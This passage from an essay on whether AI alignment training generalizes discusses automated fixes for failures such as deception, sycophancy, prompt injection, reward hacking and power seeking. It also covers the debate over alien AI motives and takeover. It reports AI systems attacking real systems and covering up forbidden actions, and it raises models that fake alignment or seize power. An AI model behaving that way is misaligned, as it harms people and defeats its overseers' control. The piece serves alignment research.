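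Large changes far from the training data can also be mistaken for transfer. Before Terry trained a model on favourite sports teams, it put more than 95% of its probability on a single answer to eight of nine political questions. Afterwards, its answers were much more spread out. On a scale from 0 to 9, noise alone changes the average of a model that always answered 9, because its answers can only go down. If a share $\varepsilon$ of its answers become random digits, the average becomes

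$$9(1-\varepsilon) + 4.5\,\varepsilon = 9 - 4.5\,\varepsilon$$

With 40% noise, support for gay marriage would fall from 9 to 7.2 without any change in political outlook. But noise does not explain everything. At that level, a model that used to answer 5 would answer 0 only 4% of the time, and both of Terry's models often answered 0 for the immigration agency ICE. Still, regional politics had not transferred, since both models changed in much the same way.

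### Fixes for ten failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reports the broadest of these tests. Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is reading). Claude could choose the training method and create the training data, but it never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

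For most failures, Claude tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score on each was the share of the gap to a perfect result that training had closed, and the overall score was the geometric mean of these scores. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 53%. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

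The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from Claude for each failure. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten.

| What the hidden benchmark changed | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Power seeking, privacy violation | New games from the same collection |
| Domain | Sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception, hallucination, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty | Science questions for a model trained to express uncertainty |
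| Domain and format | Prompt injection, social bias | An agent using tools |

Most of these tests check transfer to similar cases rather than very different ones. Petri is a more distant test because it shares no scenarios or format with the benchmarks. It uses one language model to improvise conversations designed to bring out a failure in another. The chosen methods reduced almost all of the failures there too, including on models up to 4.7 times larger.

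When Claude optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, even though Claude never trained on the benchmark. A single benchmark tests for the failure in only one format, so a method can score well by changing behaviour only in that format. Requiring progress on several benchmarks from different sources rules out many such methods.

Beating the untrained model shows that some of the improvement carried over, but not how much. Refusals may also account for part of the improvement. In the main runs, the researchers tested knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, but did not directly test whether the models refused more harmless requests. Scores for following ordinary instructions fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. Each drop was within its margin of error, but if the runs were independent and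 falls were as likely as rises, all ten scores would fall by chance about once in a thousand times. The researchers did screen for excessive refusal in later work on larger models. They did not test whether any of the gains survive extensive RL on other tasks.

In one of those later experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The early version reached 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's Petri score, so the result provides little evidence about transfer.

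### Whether alignment training generalizes well

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, gives a less favourable judgement in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also cites unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

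This is compatible with the results of Chen and colleagues. By their standard, a fix that closes a third of the gap on a new benchmark has generalized, even though two thirds of the gap remains. They also kept only the best of many methods for each failure, while Lindsey describes what alignment training often does. Small models that often fail a benchmark are also easier to improve than a model whose remaining failures are rare and appear in long tasks.

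Another view is that language models' understanding of human intent has removed most of the difficulty of giving them the intended values. Older writing on AI risk often compared the problem to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food. Nobody could define happiness in computer code, so a machine seemed bound to pursue a flawed substitute. A language model learns from ordinary usage what people mean by happiness or honesty, and it can usually infer the purpose of a vague request. Developers would then need only to train the model toward a concept it already has. The broad gains from training on reasons and on good traits support this view.

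But pretraining only makes the intended concept available. That helps with the first two of the four conditions, and a model that understands a request well will also recognise more cases. Training can still attach the value to a different concept, and another aim can still outweigh the value, as may have happened with the chatbots that encouraged delusions.

### Whether alien motives can be safe

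Yudkowsky and Soares believe that current training produces strange drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Human behaviour did this fairly well until people invented birth control. Similarly, a model's drives could produce helpful behaviour in ordinary conditions and something very different once the model has more options.

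Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) sets out the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book in three steps: current methods produce AIs with a tangle of alien drives; such an AI would most want a world that humans would find almost worthless; and a superintelligent AI could take over and create that world. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, disputes part of the first step and thinks the argument relies too heavily on AIs having long-term goals.

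Carlsmith responds to the comparison with evolution by arguing that natural selection could not have attached human motives to the concept of genetic fitness, because humans had no such concept until recently. Language models acquire concepts such as honesty early in training, which makes their motives more likely to use those concepts. He adds that people who count strange behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behaviour there as evidence that it is easier. The bad behaviour he had seen by November 2025 mostly served goals that people can understand, such as finishing a task or staying in operation.

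Carlsmith still thinks it quite plausible that AI motives will be alien. He also accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a terrible world if it pursued them with enough power. His main reply is that developers don't need to build such an AI. They need one that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to act against humans, and its motives can be strange as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. On specially altered pictures, image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, but many are still reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike their training data.

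On this view, the situations in which a value fails matter more than what it attaches to. A value could be safe despite attaching to an odd mixture of words and concepts, as long as it covers every dangerous situation that arises. But even a value attached to almost the right concept could be unsafe if the one situation it fails to cover is one in which the model could seize power.

The comparison with image classifiers is weakest when the AI has another aim and searches for ways to achieve it. Most people who photograph cats are not trying to fool a classifier, but an AI that plans will keep looking until it finds a plan that its values do not rule out. Suppose those values wrongly permit a share $\varepsilon$ of harmful plans, and the AI considers $k$ such plans. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

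$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$$

With an error rate of 1% and 300 plans, the chance of at least one error is 95%. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, known as the "nearest unblocked strategy". It is one reason he wants AIs to have few long-term goals beyond those needed to follow instructions, since an AI without a competing aim has less reason to look for such errors.

He also concedes that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and that his reply doesn't help with models that only pretend to be aligned. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes prediction harder still, because researchers can learn less from the text about why the model made a choice. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power.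 If developers have to rely on such AIs at first, he wants them to move quickly to a different arrangement.
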